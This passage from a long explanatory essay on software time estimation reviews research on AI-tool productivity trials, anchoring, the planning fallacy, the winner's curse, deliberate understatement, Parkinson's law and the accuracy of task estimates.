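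Going by those forecasts, if developers had estimated after the coin flip instead of before it, their estimates for AI tasks would have been about 24% shorter. A tool that had no effect on completion time would then have raised the ratio of actual to estimated time by about a third, and would have seemed to slow developers down substantially.

The slowdown is out of date, since it came from tools of early 2025. When METR (2026) repeated the trial from August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers were about 18% faster with AI and 47 new ones about 4% faster, though both margins of error included no effect. METR thinks the true gains were probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they were holding back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that would take two hours with AI and twenty by hand. Random assignment can't correct for this,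 because the withheld tasks were never part of the trial.

Padding would do little harm to Shore's comparison if it applied equally to all tasks. If every estimate were 50% too high, both ratios would fall by the same proportion and the relative gap between them would remain. But if people use up the extra time, both ratios drift towards 1 and a real speed-up no longer shows. This may have happened in Shore's illustration, which uses the published task records of the video game *Star Citizen*. Of 112 tasks, only two took less time than estimated, while roughly one in six took exactly the time estimated. Shore reads this as a classic sign of work growing to meet its estimate, but some developers may also have simply copied the estimate into the box for actual time.

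The ratio is itself open to Goodhart's law, because developers ranked by it could improve it by estimating higher. In *Are You Getting Your Money's Worth from AI?*, Shore therefore advises companies to use such measurements to compare ways of working, never teams or individuals, and to stop measuring once they have learned the answer.

### How much of the error is gaming?

Goodhart's law applies only when a measure worked until people came under pressure, so it doesn't explain every missed date. If engineers' private forecasts were already too short, or if the manager mistook the most likely date for a safe one, the date was misleading before anyone had a reason to distort it.

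The size and direction of an overrun don't show which of these explanations is correct. *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage* (2019) contrasts political bias, in which planners deliberately understate cost and time to win approval, with optimism bias, in which they believe their own figures. Both produce budgets that are too low and schedules that are too short.

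Confessions are better evidence of intent. In the United States, Wachs interviewed people who prepared forecasts for public transport projects, and *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) retells some of their stories. One planner had repeatedly raised the passenger figures and lowered the cost figures for a local politician who wanted a federal grant. When the project did badly, the politician blamed the staff's forecasts. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* concludes that honest error cannot explain low estimates where political pressure is high. These stories and the interviews at Swedish companies prove that deliberate distortion happens, but they can't show how much of the total error it causes. Railways are also more political than most software projects.

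Budzier and Flyvbjerg (2013), in *Double Whammy*, tried to separate the causes statistically, using the cost records of 1,471 information technology projects, most of them run by the US federal government. They found two breaks in the distribution of overruns, at 30% under budget and 48% over. The 77% of projects between these points roughly followed a bell curve, with an average overrun of 3.6%. Another 17% overran by more than 48%, forming a long tail that they attributed to rare disasters planners had failed to consider. They attributed the remaining 6%, which came in more than 30% under budget, to politically motivated budget cuts.

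The long tail is convincing, but the political reading of the 6% is not. A project can cost far less than planned because someone padded the budget, because the team dropped half the features or because the first estimate was an honest mistake, and the curve's shape doesn't show which. The federal projects also counted as finished only if they had spent at least 90% of their budget, which may have excluded many that finished well under budget. And if a planner lowballed a project by 30% to get it approved, it would be in the middle group, where it would look the same as a project whose planner was just optimistic.

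For software, the most useful evidence so far comes from a Norwegian company where Grimstad and colleagues asked what each estimate meant. One of the company's two groups of projects had openly included buffers in its estimates. When the researchers removed those buffers, nearly all of the gap between the groups disappeared. The gap had come from misunderstanding what the estimates meant, though it could have been mistaken for optimism in one group and padding in the other. The overrun that remained in both groups came from optimism, added work or both. The study covered only one company, and people who pad in secret wouldn't have reported a buffer to remove.

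The METR trial shows that forecasts can be badly wrong even when very little is at stake. Its developers chose their own tasks, earned $150 an hour and had no customer waiting for a date, yet they expected AI to speed them up when it actually slowed them down. After finishing, they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. But they were predicting the effect of an unfamiliar tool, which may be harder than predicting a finishing date.

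A company could separate the causes better by collecting two dates for each job. The engineer would privately give a P50 to someone with no say over pay or deadlines, and the team would give its official date as usual and note what it was meant to represent. If the team met the private P50s about half the time but the official dates didn't match their stated meaning, incentives would be the likely cause. If the private dates were just as early as the official ones, the engineers would sincerely be underestimating the work, and removing the pressure wouldn't help much. Another test is to change the reward, either by paying people for accuracy in a laboratory or by easing the penalty for lateness on some projects and not others. Changing the penalty gives people a reason to change their dates if they are protecting themselves, but not if they merely misjudge the work.

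## Why do estimates made under pressure come out too short?

Some people deliberately shorten an estimate to please a manager or get a project approved. But estimates made under pressure can also be too short when everyone is honest. Someone who has just heard the date a manager wants tends to give an answer close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. People also expect a task to go smoothly even when they know that similar tasks ran late, which is called the planning fallacy. And a customer who accepts the lowest of several offers will often pick one from a bidder who accidentally underestimated the work. Each cause needs its own remedy, so a company has to work out which of them is shortening its estimates.

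### Anchoring on a figure someone has named

Aranda (2005) tested anchoring in software estimation and explains it as a failure to adjust far enough. A person who hears a possible answer to a hard question starts from that answer and adjusts towards something more plausible, but often stops too soon.

*The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimation* (Jørgensen, 2008) describes an experiment in which software professionals at an estimation seminar all estimated the effort needed for the same system. One group read that the customer thought 1,000 hours was reasonable, another read 50 hours, and a third read no figure. The instructions added that the customer knew very little about the effort involved and told the estimators not to let the customer's expectations affect them.

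The group that read a figure of 1,000 hours estimated 555 hours on average, the group given no figure estimated 456, and the group that read 50 hours estimated 99. No participant felt that the figure had affected them much, and most said it hadn't affected them at all. Matsubara and colleagues report that the effects were medium to large in Jørgensen and Sjøberg's experiment on customer expectations.

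A question can have the same effect as a customer's opinion. Science Norway's *This makes us miss the mark in completion time* describes several trials that the psychologist Erik Løhre ran with a total of 381 professional developers. In one trial, he first asked some developers whether a library system would take less than ten hours. They then estimated about 30 hours, while those who didn't get the question estimated about 60. In another, he asked whether a web application would take less than 1,000 hours. Nearly everyone thought it would, but they went on to estimate 160 hours on average, against 40 in the control group. Anchoring can therefore lengthen estimates as well as shorten them, but under pressure it usually shortens them because managers usually mention dates they would like.

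These experiments may exaggerate the effect. The participants had little time, worked alone and didn't always know the kind of system they were estimating. Jørgensen and Stein Grimstad therefore hired 46 software companies in Eastern Europe and Asia, for an average of about $1,500 each, to estimate five projects. They randomly gave each company either a project's original specification or an altered one. The companies knew they would not be invited to build the systems, so a low estimate could not win them a contract.

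| Change to the specification | Median estimate with the change | Median estimate without it | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Same text on 3 pages instead of 12 | 295 hours | 330 hours | −11% |
| Client's uninformed budget, worth about 100 hours | 724 hours | 956 hours | −24% |
| Client expects the work to take three weeks | 142 hours | 214 hours | −34% |

In *The Impact of Irrelevant and Misleading Information on Software Development Effort Estimates*, Jørgensen and Grimstad (2011) report that only the short deadline led to a large and statistically significant decrease in effort estimates. The short deadline was also the only change whose effect was almost as strong as in the laboratory. In his 2008 talk, however, Jørgensen had called the effect of the budget significant.

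When the client wanted the system in three weeks, the companies cut their estimates of total hours by a third. Such a deadline should increase the total hours, if it affects them at all, because more people have to work at once and spend time coordinating. The result rests on one project and 45 estimates, but of these experiments, this one is the most similar to a manager naming a date.

In *Human Biases in Forecasting of Work-Effort*, Jørgensen and Grimstad suggest why the deadline mattered more. Experienced estimators with enough time can mostly disregard irrelevant information. They find it much harder to disregard information that is relevant but misleading about the size of the work. A requested date is of this second kind. The team needs it to plan, but it doesn't show how much work there is.

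Anchors also affect estimates of calendar time. Lorko, Servátka and Zhang studied this effect in the laboratory in *Anchoring in Project Duration Estimation* (2019). In *A Better Way to Avoid Project Delays* (2025), they warn managers that anchors strongly affect timelines and budgets, and advise them to watch for uninformed anchors and use helpful ones. The time a similar project took would be a helpful anchor.

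The way a manager phrases the question can also anchor an estimate. In *The Effects of Request Formats on Judgment-based Effort Estimation*, Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik compared "How much effort is required to complete X?" with "How much can be completed in Y work-hours?" Software professionals who got the second question gave much lower estimates for the same work. This is a problem for Goedecke's method, which starts from the date and works out what the team could build by then. Trimming the feature list has a similar problem. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018) note in *How We Predict Time Usage* that when someone removes work from a project and asks for a new estimate, it tends to be more optimistic than the old one.

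Anchoring may be partly social. It Will Never Work in Theory (2012), a blog about software engineering research, describes a study for which Jørgensen and Grimstad hired 374 developers from several countries. Developers who saw themselves more in terms of their relationships with others gave more biased estimates. Jørgensen and Grimstad suggest that such people look harder for hidden messages in what a client says and care more about giving an acceptable answer.

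Teaching people about the bias reduces it but doesn't eliminate it. Shepperd, Mair and Jørgensen, in *An Experimental Evaluation of a De-biasing Intervention for Professional Software Developers*, tested 410 developers, some of whom first attended a workshop on biases. High and low anchors moved the groups' average answers 1.19 standard deviations apart, a large effect, among developers who hadn't attended the workshop, and 0.72 apart among those who had.

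### The planning fallacy

An engineer may give a date that is too early even when no one has suggested one. In *Intuitive Prediction*, Kahneman and Tversky (1977) attributed this to people thinking through the steps of the task in front of them and neglecting how long similar tasks have taken.

Buehler, Griffin and Ross tested the idea in five studies. In the best known, 37 psychology students predicted when they would finish their honours theses. On average, they expected to take 34 days but took more than 55. Only about 30% finished by the date they had predicted. In other studies, students who thought aloud while predicting talked mostly about how the task would unfold, and rarely about earlier tasks. When they did remember being late, they blamed causes that seemed unlikely to recur.

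Buehler and colleagues (1994) point out that people combine fairly pessimistic general beliefs with optimistic specific ones. An engineer can believe that the company's projects always run late and that this one won't. The bias disappeared when students had to connect their past experience to the current prediction. Observers didn't show it when predicting how long someone else would take, and tended to overestimate instead.

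Estimates can come out too short without pressure, but pressure seems to make the problem worse. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe an experiment with a paper-folding task in which some participants could earn money for being among the fastest. Those participants predicted shorter times than the unpaid group but took about as long. An engineer who badly wants to finish early may make the same mistake by counting on extra effort that saves little time.

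In another experiment they describe, participants wrote about a time when they had power over someone, or when someone had power over them. Those who wrote about having power then predicted shorter times for a formatting task. If this carries over to companies, managers will tend to underestimate how long work takes, so their own sense of it is a poor basis for challenging an engineer's estimate.

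Discussing the estimate as a team may not help either. *Is your time always running out* (Jarrett, 2005) reports on two studies by Buehler and colleagues that followed hundreds of business students. Working in groups made the students' predictions even more optimistic.

However, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen found overestimates as often as underestimates when they reviewed the research on time prediction. Estimates for small software tasks were unbiased or too high, while projects of at least 100 hours had a median overrun of about 20%. The researchers warn against being too reassured by unbiased laboratory results, because laboratory tasks are short and seldom go wrong.

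In a thesis on how people estimate the length of tasks, Thomas found that people who had already done all or most of the same task made more accurate predictions. This suggests that people use their experience when it closely matches the work. A software team building something for the first time has less of that experience to use.

Some apparent optimism may also come from people trying to make a good impression. A commenter on the LessWrong page *planning fallacy* quotes Wikipedia's account of an experiment in which people who predicted anonymously showed no optimistic bias. This evidence is weak and third-hand, but a company could easily run the same test on its own teams.

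### Choosing the lowest of several honest offers

Suppose five companies bid for a job that would take any of them 1,000 hours. Each estimates the job honestly and is as likely to guess too high as too low. Their errors follow a lognormal distribution, like the durations in the ten-week example, but with a standard deviation of 0.3 on the log scale. About two-thirds of such bids fall between 741 and 1,350 hours.

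The customer takes the lowest of five bids. Each bid is 1,000 × e^(0.3z), where z is a random draw from the standard bell curve. The lowest draw is above a given z only if all five are, which has probability (1 − Φ(z))^5, where Φ(z) is the chance that a single draw falls below z. At the median winning bid, this probability is one half, so 1 − Φ(z) = 0.871 and z is about −1.13. Since e^(0.3 × −1.13) is about 0.71, the median winning bid is about 710.

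The winning bid is therefore typically about 710 hours, and the job overruns it by 40%. The winner's estimate is too low unless all five bids are too high, which happens one time in 32. The customer will conclude that software companies are far too optimistic, even though none of the five was biased.

This is the regressional effect from the previous section, which economists call the winner's curse when it happens in bidding. It gets worse with more bidders and with greater uncertainty about the work:

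| Number of bidders | Typical winning bid if log errors have SD 0.1 | SD 0.3 | SD 0.5 | Chance that the winner's estimate is too low |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.00 of the true figure | 1.00 | 1.00 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 75% |
| 5 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.57 | 97% |
| 10 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 99.9% |

A company can create the same problem internally, without any bidding, when a manager asks five engineers how long a feature will take and assigns it to the one who gives the shortest estimate.

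Matsubara and colleagues cite a 2013 study of selection bias in software projects by Jørgensen for a strong relationship between how much clients favour low estimates and how far projects overrun. Jørgensen found that in typical cases with five to ten bidders, it may make sense for a company to add about 15% to its estimate to compensate. The bidders in the example above would have to add 40%. Their figure is probably higher because the customer in the example looks only at price, and because some real companies bid low when they can work faster.

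A customer usually can't tell whether a company bid low because it works fast or because it doesn't understand the work. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen describe a study in which 35 companies bid for the same project. The 17 that took part in a preliminary study, and so knew more about the work, bid about 70% more on average than the others. Companies with experience of similar projects also bid about 60% more than those without.

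But in another case, Jørgensen and his colleagues had seven companies bid for a project and then build it. One company's estimate was only 18% of the median, and a customer who automatically rejected the lowest bid would have ruled it out. To the researchers' surprise, it turned out to be the most competent of the seven and delivered good work on time, in the hours it had predicted.

The winner's curse is also hard for a bidder to notice from its own records. It learns the true hours only for the jobs it wins, and those are mostly the ones it underestimated. Its estimates may still be right on average across all its bids, in which case training its estimators to be less optimistic would correct for a bias they don't have.

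### Understating the work to win approval

Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, thinks much underestimation is deliberate. He uses the term "strategic misrepresentation" for planners and promoters understating costs and overstating benefits so that their project gets approved ahead of others. In 2002 Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl compared estimated and actual costs for 258 transport projects. Nearly nine in ten had cost more than estimated, and the average overrun was 28%. Estimates had not improved in 70 years. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues argued that lying explains this pattern better than honest mistakes, which should include overestimates as well as underestimates and become smaller as planners learn.

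The five honest bidders show a gap in this argument. Their customer will see an overrun 97% of the time for as long as it keeps choosing the lowest bid. Governments that choose among many proposed roads and railways partly by cost could get the same one-sided, persistent errors from honest planners. The planning fallacy would also produce such errors, since people who explain away past delays don't learn much from them. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen accept that people sometimes lie to get projects approved, but they think the claim that deception is the main cause is poorly documented, at least for time estimates.

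One way to look for the effect of pressure is to compare a project's estimates from before and after approval. A report on 31 large Norwegian road projects found no overrun on average against the budgets set when work began. But the same projects cost 53% more than the first figures parliament received, when it was deciding whether to build the roads. The forecasters could evidently produce accurate figures once approval no longer depended on them, which fits Flyvbjerg's account. However, they also knew more about each road by then, and some of the projects had probably grown in scope.

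A strong motive to estimate low doesn't prove that people knew their estimate was too low. The county of Lillehammer estimated that hosting the 1994 Winter Olympics would cost around €100 million, and the final cost was close to €1 billion. The county stood to receive most of the benefit and pay little of the bill, so it had a strong motive to estimate low, but its officials may have believed their figure because they wanted to.

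In software, the evidence is mainly what people admit or suspect. In one survey of information technology professionals that Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen cite, 66% reported lying in connection with estimates of cost and time. Asked how common such lying was, respondents most often said it probably occurred in at least half of projects, but answers ranged from under 10% to over 90%. The 48 practitioners whom Magazinius and Feldt surveyed thought deliberate distortion was much rarer. Some of the disagreement may be about what counts as a lie, since even a very early date is usually possible.

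### Telling the causes apart

To find out which cause is at work, a company can compare estimates that differ in one respect:

| Cause | Comparison that would reveal it | Remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anchoring | People who have heard the requested date give shorter estimates than people who haven't | Get the estimate before anyone mentions a date |
| Planning fallacy | People who have heard no date and have nothing to gain still give estimates shorter than similar work took | Start from the records of similar work |
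| Selection | The whole set of estimates is about right, but the chosen one is too low | Add a correction to the chosen estimate, and give bidders better information |
| Deliberate understatement | People privately expect a later date than the one they submit | Change what people gain from a low figure, or use a forecaster with no stake in approval |

The private P50 from the previous section would expose deliberate understatement but not anchoring. An engineer who has already heard the date will probably give a forecast that is too short even in private, and sincerely believe it. To detect anchoring, the company needs a second estimator who hasn't heard the date.

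Jørgensen therefore recommends that someone other than the estimator prepare the description of the work and remove any misleading information, including what the client hopes to pay. Anyone who knows which answer people want should not take part in the estimating. This is hard to arrange in a small company where everyone knows about the trade show.

The usual remedy for the planning fallacy is what Kahneman and Lovallo call the outside view. The forecaster starts from how long similar finished projects took, then considers what is special about the new one. The Project Management Institute's *Planning for the planning fallacy* recommends this approach for projects generally. It would also help against an anchor, because it gives the estimator a better starting number. But a planner who wants a low figure could still choose only the quick projects for comparison.

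The bias from choosing the lowest bid can be reduced without changing how people estimate. If better information reduced the five bidders' errors from 0.3 to 0.1 on the log scale, the typical winning bid would rise from 0.71 to 0.89 of the true figure. The customer could also expect the lowest bid to be too low and budget for more.

These causes can compound. Suppose the client in the five-bidder example announces a three-week deadline, and every bidder cuts its estimate by a third, as the companies in the field experiment did. The typical winning bid is then about 0.47 of the true figure, so the job will take more than twice as long as the winner estimated. Keeping the deadline out of the specification would raise the winning bid to only 0.71 of the true figure.

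## What happens to the work once a date must be met?

A team that has promised a date usually changes its work to meet it. If the date is too early, the team may add people, drop features or test less. If the date is generous, the team may use all the time it has. The finishing date therefore depends partly on the estimate, so finishing on time doesn't prove that the estimate was a good forecast.

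### Parkinson's law in the laboratory

In a 1955 satirical essay on the growth of government offices, the British historian C. Northcote Parkinson wrote that "work expands so as to fill the time available for its completion". Managers sometimes cite this idea, now called Parkinson's law, to justify a tighter deadline.

A company's own records are a poor test of Parkinson's law. If a team promises fifteen weeks and takes fifteen, the work may have needed all of that time, or the team may have been nearly finished after ten and slowed down. Lorko, Servátka and Zhang (2022), in *Hidden inefficiency*, avoided this problem by running an experiment at a business school in Sydney.

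The participants, mostly business students, worked through five tables. Each table had 100 cells containing either the letter S or the number 5, and the participants had to tick every S. The software rejected a table until it was completely correct, so everyone delivered identical work. They did this three times, and before each round they estimated how long the five tables would take them. They could check the elapsed time on screen. The analysis covers 198 people, excluding eight who had misunderstood the instructions.

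In some rounds, participants earned money only for accuracy, receiving 20 Australian dollars minus 10 cents for each second their estimate was off, early or late. In other rounds, they also earned a speed bonus of 3,000 dollars divided by the number of seconds they took, so finishing in five minutes added ten dollars. A group of 59 worked for accuracy alone in the first and third rounds and for accuracy and speed in the second, while a group of 57 did the reverse. Two control groups of 41 kept the same terms throughout. One earned the speed bonus plus a fixed ten dollars, and the other earned a flat 20 dollars.

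When people were paid only for accuracy, their estimates were 51 seconds (about 16%) higher than when they were also paid for speed, and they took 24 seconds (about 7%) longer to do the work. Adding the speed bonus did not make the estimates significantly less accurate, and people submitted about as many incorrect tables with it as without it.

The averages for the third round, in seconds, show where the extra time went:

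| What the round paid for | Estimate | Time taken | Size of error | Each of the first four tables | Last table |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy only | 329 | 343 | 25 | 61 | 99 |
| Accuracy and speed | 318 | 312 | 42 | 58 | 80 |
| Speed only | 277 | 286 | 58 | 56 | 63 |
| Nothing (flat fee) | 373 | 319 | 71 | 62 | 70 |

People paid only for accurate estimates did the first four tables at about the same pace as people on a flat fee, but spent 99 seconds on the last one, compared with 70 for the flat-fee group. They also checked the elapsed time about five times in the round, while the flat-fee group hardly ever looked. Many of those paid for accuracy were evidently waiting until the elapsed time matched their estimate.

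One participant expected to need about six minutes and allowed eight, "as time did not matter". Another regretted giving an honest first estimate: "I should have just put in a big estimate and finish it slowly". Others noticed this opportunity but made little use of it, presumably because it seemed dishonest.

Lorko and colleagues conclude that paying for accuracy led people to inflate their estimates deliberately. The comments show that some did, but the averages are less clear. Someone who plans to work slowly should forecast a longer time, so part of the 51 seconds may be honest forecasting. The flat-fee group gave even higher estimates with nothing to gain from them, probably because they put little thought into estimating. With practice, the difference in estimates between the two main groups shrank from 127 seconds in the first round to 32 in the second and 11 in the third, while the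 difference in working time was 30, 18 and 31 seconds. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people slow down to match an estimate than that they keep padding it.

The speed bonus worked well here, but a company that copied it would face two problems. The first is cost, since the bonus added about ten dollars to a round and saved 24 seconds. The researchers did not weigh this cost against the benefit, though they cite a study of California highway contracts by Lewis and Bajari in which drivers gained far more from faster construction than the bonuses cost. The second is that developers can often earn a bonus by doing worse work, which was impossible in the experiment because the software rejected any table with a mistake.

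### Traces in time sheets

The *Star Citizen* task records that Shore used as an illustration show what waiting for the estimate might look like in a real company. Shore's graph includes a lognormal curve, fitted to the ratios of actual to estimated time, that matches the late tasks almost perfectly. The curve implies that about 20 of the 112 tasks should have finished at various times on or before their estimates. Instead, all but two of those took exactly the estimated time.

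Baker and Trietsch (2010), in *Research Notes for Appendix A*, describe this pattern with what they call the Parkinson distribution. If a team promises q weeks and the work needs Y weeks, the recorded time is the larger of the two. In a more general version, the team hides only some of its early finishes. The model applies whether or not the work expands, because a developer who finishes on Tuesday and reports it on Friday produces the same record as one who keeps polishing until Friday.

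In *Modeling activity times by the Parkinson distribution with a lognormal core*, Trietsch, Mazmanyan and colleagues (2012) tested the model on project data from several sources. They found that activity times fit a lognormal after allowing for rounding and hidden early finishes. This gives some support to the curve in the ten-week example, but some of the data was rough. In one set of five projects that Baker and Trietsch mention, all the estimates were in months and nearly all the actual times were in whole weeks.

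Time sheets can also show a pile-up even when no one delays finishing a task. In Shape of Code's *Why is actual implementation time often reported in whole hours?* (2025), Derek Jones suggests three reasons why developers record whole hours. They may fill the rest of the hour with something else, as Parkinson's law predicts. They may push themselves to finish by the hour, like marathon runners aiming for a particular time. Or they may finish the task and use the last few minutes for small housekeeping jobs, with their manager's knowledge.

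Rounding can also make a recorded time match its estimate. Jones examined ten years of one company's task records and found that about 90% of the recorded times for tasks estimated at a few hours were multiples of 15 minutes. A developer who takes 56 minutes over a one-hour task will probably write down an hour. Developers recorded exactly one hour for 44% of the tasks they had estimated at an hour, and a shorter time for at least 21%. So even if every exact match were a hidden early finish, these developers would have hidden at most about two-thirds of their early finishes. The same calculation for *Star Citizen* gives a maximum of about nine in ten. The true shares are probably lower, because some tasks do take about as long as people expect.

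Recent records have a similar weakness. Shape of Code's *Task implementation time with/without LLM access* (2026) analyses tasks at Kultrix, a small product studio in Ukraine where only some people had access to an AI model. The recorded times peak at eight hours, which suggests that people often entered a full working day. Tasks done with access took half an hour less on average than tasks done without it, and the average for all tasks was 5.6 hours. If developers who saved time with AI still recorded a full day, the true saving was larger.

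Jones could not tell his three explanations apart using estimates and recorded times. He also looked for rigorous research on Parkinson's law and found none, although the law was 70 years old by then. The Sydney experiment supports the narrower claim that people often use up spare time when they can see the clock and gain nothing by finishing early. It doesn't show how much time a three-month software project loses this way.

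### What lost early finishes cost

The Parkinson distribution gives a way to calculate what is at stake. In the ten-week example, the work takes 11.3 weeks on average. Suppose the team promises a date and never passes on an early finish. When the work runs late, nothing changes. When it would have finished early, the project now takes until the promised date. The new average is

average time = 11.3 + E[max(q − Y, 0)],

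where the last term is the average time lost between the real finish and the promised date, counting late projects as zero.

| Promised date | Weeks promised | Chance of meeting it | Average time if early finishes are lost | Average loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P30 | 7.7 | 30% | 11.9 weeks | 0.6 weeks |
| P50 | 10.0 | 50% | 12.8 weeks | 1.5 weeks |
| P80 | 15.2 | 80% | 16.3 weeks | 5.0 weeks |
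| P90 | 19.0 | 90% | 19.5 weeks | 8.2 weeks |

The team that promises the P80 date meets it 80% of the time, so its forecasts pass a calibration test. But its projects take five weeks longer on average than they need to. The manager may be impressed, because four in five projects finish exactly on the promised day.

The loss grows when one job has to wait for another. If the team promises a P80 date for each of two ten-week jobs done in sequence and never gains time from finishing early, the two jobs take 32.7 weeks on average instead of 22.7.

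These figures are the worst case. If the team hid only half of its early finishes, the P80 promise would lose two and a half weeks instead of five. Some of that time may also go to good use, such as the testing and bug fixes that the Brazilian developers used their padding for. An early finish also isn't always worth much. If the software is for a trade show in week 15, finishing in week ten frees the team for other work, but the show is still in week 15.

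A company can promise customers the P80 date and still start the next job as soon as the current one is done. It loses the five weeks only if the team treats the promised date as the day to finish, or has a reason not to report finishing early.

### Estimates that make themselves come true

*On the Utility of Historical Project Statistics for Cost and Schedule Estimation* (Abdel-Hamid, 1990) used a simulation to study how an estimate changes a whole project. The model, based on interviews with project managers in five organisations, covers hiring, training, productivity, errors and planning. Abdel-Hamid first checked that it could reproduce a real NASA project to write control software for a satellite. NASA had expected 1,100 person-days of work over 320 working days. The software turned out 50% larger than planned, and the project took 2,200 person-days over 380 working days.

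Abdel-Hamid then reran the project with two sets of starting estimates. One came from COCOMO, a widely used formula that predicts effort from the size of the software. The other came from WHIZ, an invented tool that gave a much higher effort figure. Both predicted a duration of 237 days.

| | COCOMO | WHIZ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimated effort | 1,305 person-days | 3,500 person-days |
| Error against the real project's 2,200 | 41% | 59% |
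| Simulated effort when the project starts from this estimate | 2,588 person-days | 3,516 person-days |
| Error against the simulated result | 50% | 0.5% |
| Simulated duration | 316 days | 243 days |

WHIZ looks almost perfectly accurate when each simulated project starts from its own estimate, although COCOMO looks more accurate when both are judged against the real project. WHIZ's high estimate led the simulated managers to hire a large team at the start, and the project then used nearly all the effort they had allowed for. It finished 73 days sooner than the COCOMO project but used over a third more effort. A company that chose its estimating method by accuracy alone would choose WHIZ, and might never learn that it could have built the same software with much less effort.

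In another set of runs, Abdel-Hamid gave the managers the correct size of the software, kept the schedule at 380 days and gradually lowered the estimate of effort from 2,200 person-days. At first the project took less effort, because the team spent less time on unnecessary features and slack. The saving reached 234 person-days, or about 11%, at an estimate of 1,900. Below that, effort rose again, because the project started with too few people and had to hire more near the end, when newcomers took a lot of effort to train.

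This is a reason to be careful about cutting estimates because of Parkinson's law. A cut saves money only while there is slack to remove, and the manager usually can't tell how much there is. The simulation can't confirm the law, because Abdel-Hamid assumed when building the model that people use up spare time. The figure of 1,900 also applies only to this project.

The result also suggests that historical data can mislead planners. The real project's 2,200 person-days included extra effort caused by hiring late after a bad estimate. If NASA used that figure to plan an identical project, the new team would probably use all 2,200 person-days, and the work would seem to require that many.

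### When the date is too early

People work to a deadline as well as to an estimate. In one of Buehler and colleagues' studies, most of the students who overran their own predictions still finished by a fixed deadline. Abdel-Hamid cites a report by the software engineer Barry Boehm that members of one software team doubled their effort as major milestones approached. But a team can't keep that up for long, and if too much work remains, something other than effort has to change.

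NASA's satellite software had to be complete 90 days before launch, so managers couldn't let the date slip far. They kept to the original schedule for most of the project even as the software grew, then hired rapidly near the end to meet the date. New people take time to become useful, and experienced colleagues have to stop their own work to train them. A larger team also spends more time on coordination.

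The managers might have hired earlier if they had known how far behind the project was. Programmers find it hard to tell whether a program is 40% or 50% complete, so they often report the time they have spent divided by the time in the plan, which makes the work appear to be on schedule. On the NASA project, reported progress matched the plan until the work was supposedly 80% to 90% complete, and then almost stopped. Managers also have reasons not to revise a date they know to be wrong. One, according to Tom DeMarco, a writer on software management whom Abdel-Hamid quotes, is the risk of having to revise it again and "looking bad twice".

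What a team sacrifices to meet a date depends on what else its managers ask for, and quality may suffer if they ask only about dates and costs. In *The Impact of Goals on Software Project Management* (Abdel-Hamid, Sengupta and Swett, 1999), participants managed a simulated software project with goals for either cost and schedule or quality and schedule. The cost group spent less and was more willing to let the finishing date slip. The quality group hired more people in the later stages and put a larger share of them on quality assurance, which produced better software.

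Experience doesn't seem to protect managers from these problems. *The Experience Trap* (Sengupta, Abdel-Hamid and Van Wassenhove, 2008) describes tests in which hundreds of experienced project managers played computer games that simulated software projects. The results included missed deadlines, overspending and large numbers of defects. Van Wassenhove told INSEAD Knowledge that many managers received feedback, played again and made the same mistakes. A common one was to add staff when the project changed, without allowing time to hire and train them. A game leaves out much of what a real manager would know about the team, so the results don't show how often these mistakes happen in companies.

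Testing is easy to cut because it comes late, when little time is left, and because the damage doesn't show until after delivery. The Norwegian team that met its deadline by testing less was lucky that only minor failures followed.

A small cut in testing can do more harm than it seems to. Suppose a program contains 80 bugs and testers find half of the remaining bugs each day. Ten bugs are left after three days, and five after four. On these assumptions, when the Brazilian tester gave up one of four days to make the estimate easier to defend, the customer would have received the software one day earlier with twice as many bugs. Real testing is less regular, but testers usually find fewer bugs as they go on and still find some in the last days.

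A team can also save time by taking shortcuts in the code. Software engineers call the result technical debt, because the team loses time later whenever someone has to change that code. Whether the debt is worth taking on depends on how much more work the code will need. In a simple model on Shape of Code, Jones compares the time needed to tidy the code with the time the mess adds to each later coding session. If both grow with the amount of code at the same rate, tidying saves time overall once the number of later sessions exceeds the tidying time divided by the time added per session. For example, a shortcut that would take three days to tidy and adds half a day to each session is worth tidying if there will be more than six sessions. The shortcut is probably sensible for a trade show demonstration that nobody will use again.

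The model depends on assumptions about how these costs grow, which Jones did not test against project data. Its main practical difficulty is that the people who choose the date often don't have to deal with the technical debt. The first project finishes on time, so its records show that it met its estimate. The next team to change that code takes longer than expected and records an overrun, although part of its work belonged to the earlier project.

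## How far off are software estimates in practice?

Developers' estimates for tasks of a few hours are usually within a factor of two of the actual time. Whole projects take roughly a quarter longer than planned on average, but a few take or cost several times the estimate. Both figures may make estimating look easier than it is, because people adjust their work to match the estimate.

### Tasks of a few hours

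Most of what researchers know about task estimates comes from two collections of company records, SiP and CESAW. SiP holds about 10,100 estimates made between 2004 and 2014 at Software in Partnership, which built back-office systems for insurers. Derek Jones found many rounded times in these records. CESAW covers 61,817 tasks from 45 projects, including some for safety-critical avionics. The developers on these projects timed their work with an electronic stopwatch.

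In 2026 the Software Excellence Alliance released a much larger collection, the SEA Data Warehouse, with 679,904 tasks from 1,211 projects. CESAW makes up roughly a tenth of it. The records include estimates and actual times, but Jones's first analysis, *Detailed management data on 1,211 software projects* (Shape of Code, 2026), covers project size rather than estimate accuracy.

In almost every collection of short tasks done inside a company, about 30% of estimates are accurate, 68% are within a factor of two and 95% are within a factor of four, according to Jones's summary of the earlier data in *What is known about software effort estimation in 2024* (Shape of Code, 2024). A task estimated at eight hours will therefore take between four and sixteen about two-thirds of the time.

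For SiP and CESAW, Jones did not get these factors by counting tasks. He fitted a line to the logarithms of the estimated and actual times and measured how widely the tasks scattered around it. The 68% and 95% are the shares of a bell curve that lie within one and two standard deviations. The results, on Shape of Code, show that "a factor of two" is a little generous to the CESAW developers:

| Actual time divided by estimate | SiP | CESAW |
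| --- | --- | --- |
| Range for about 68% of tasks | 0.46 to 2.0 | 0.29 to 2.4 |
| Range for about 95% of tasks | 0.25 to 4.1 | 0.1 to 6.5 |

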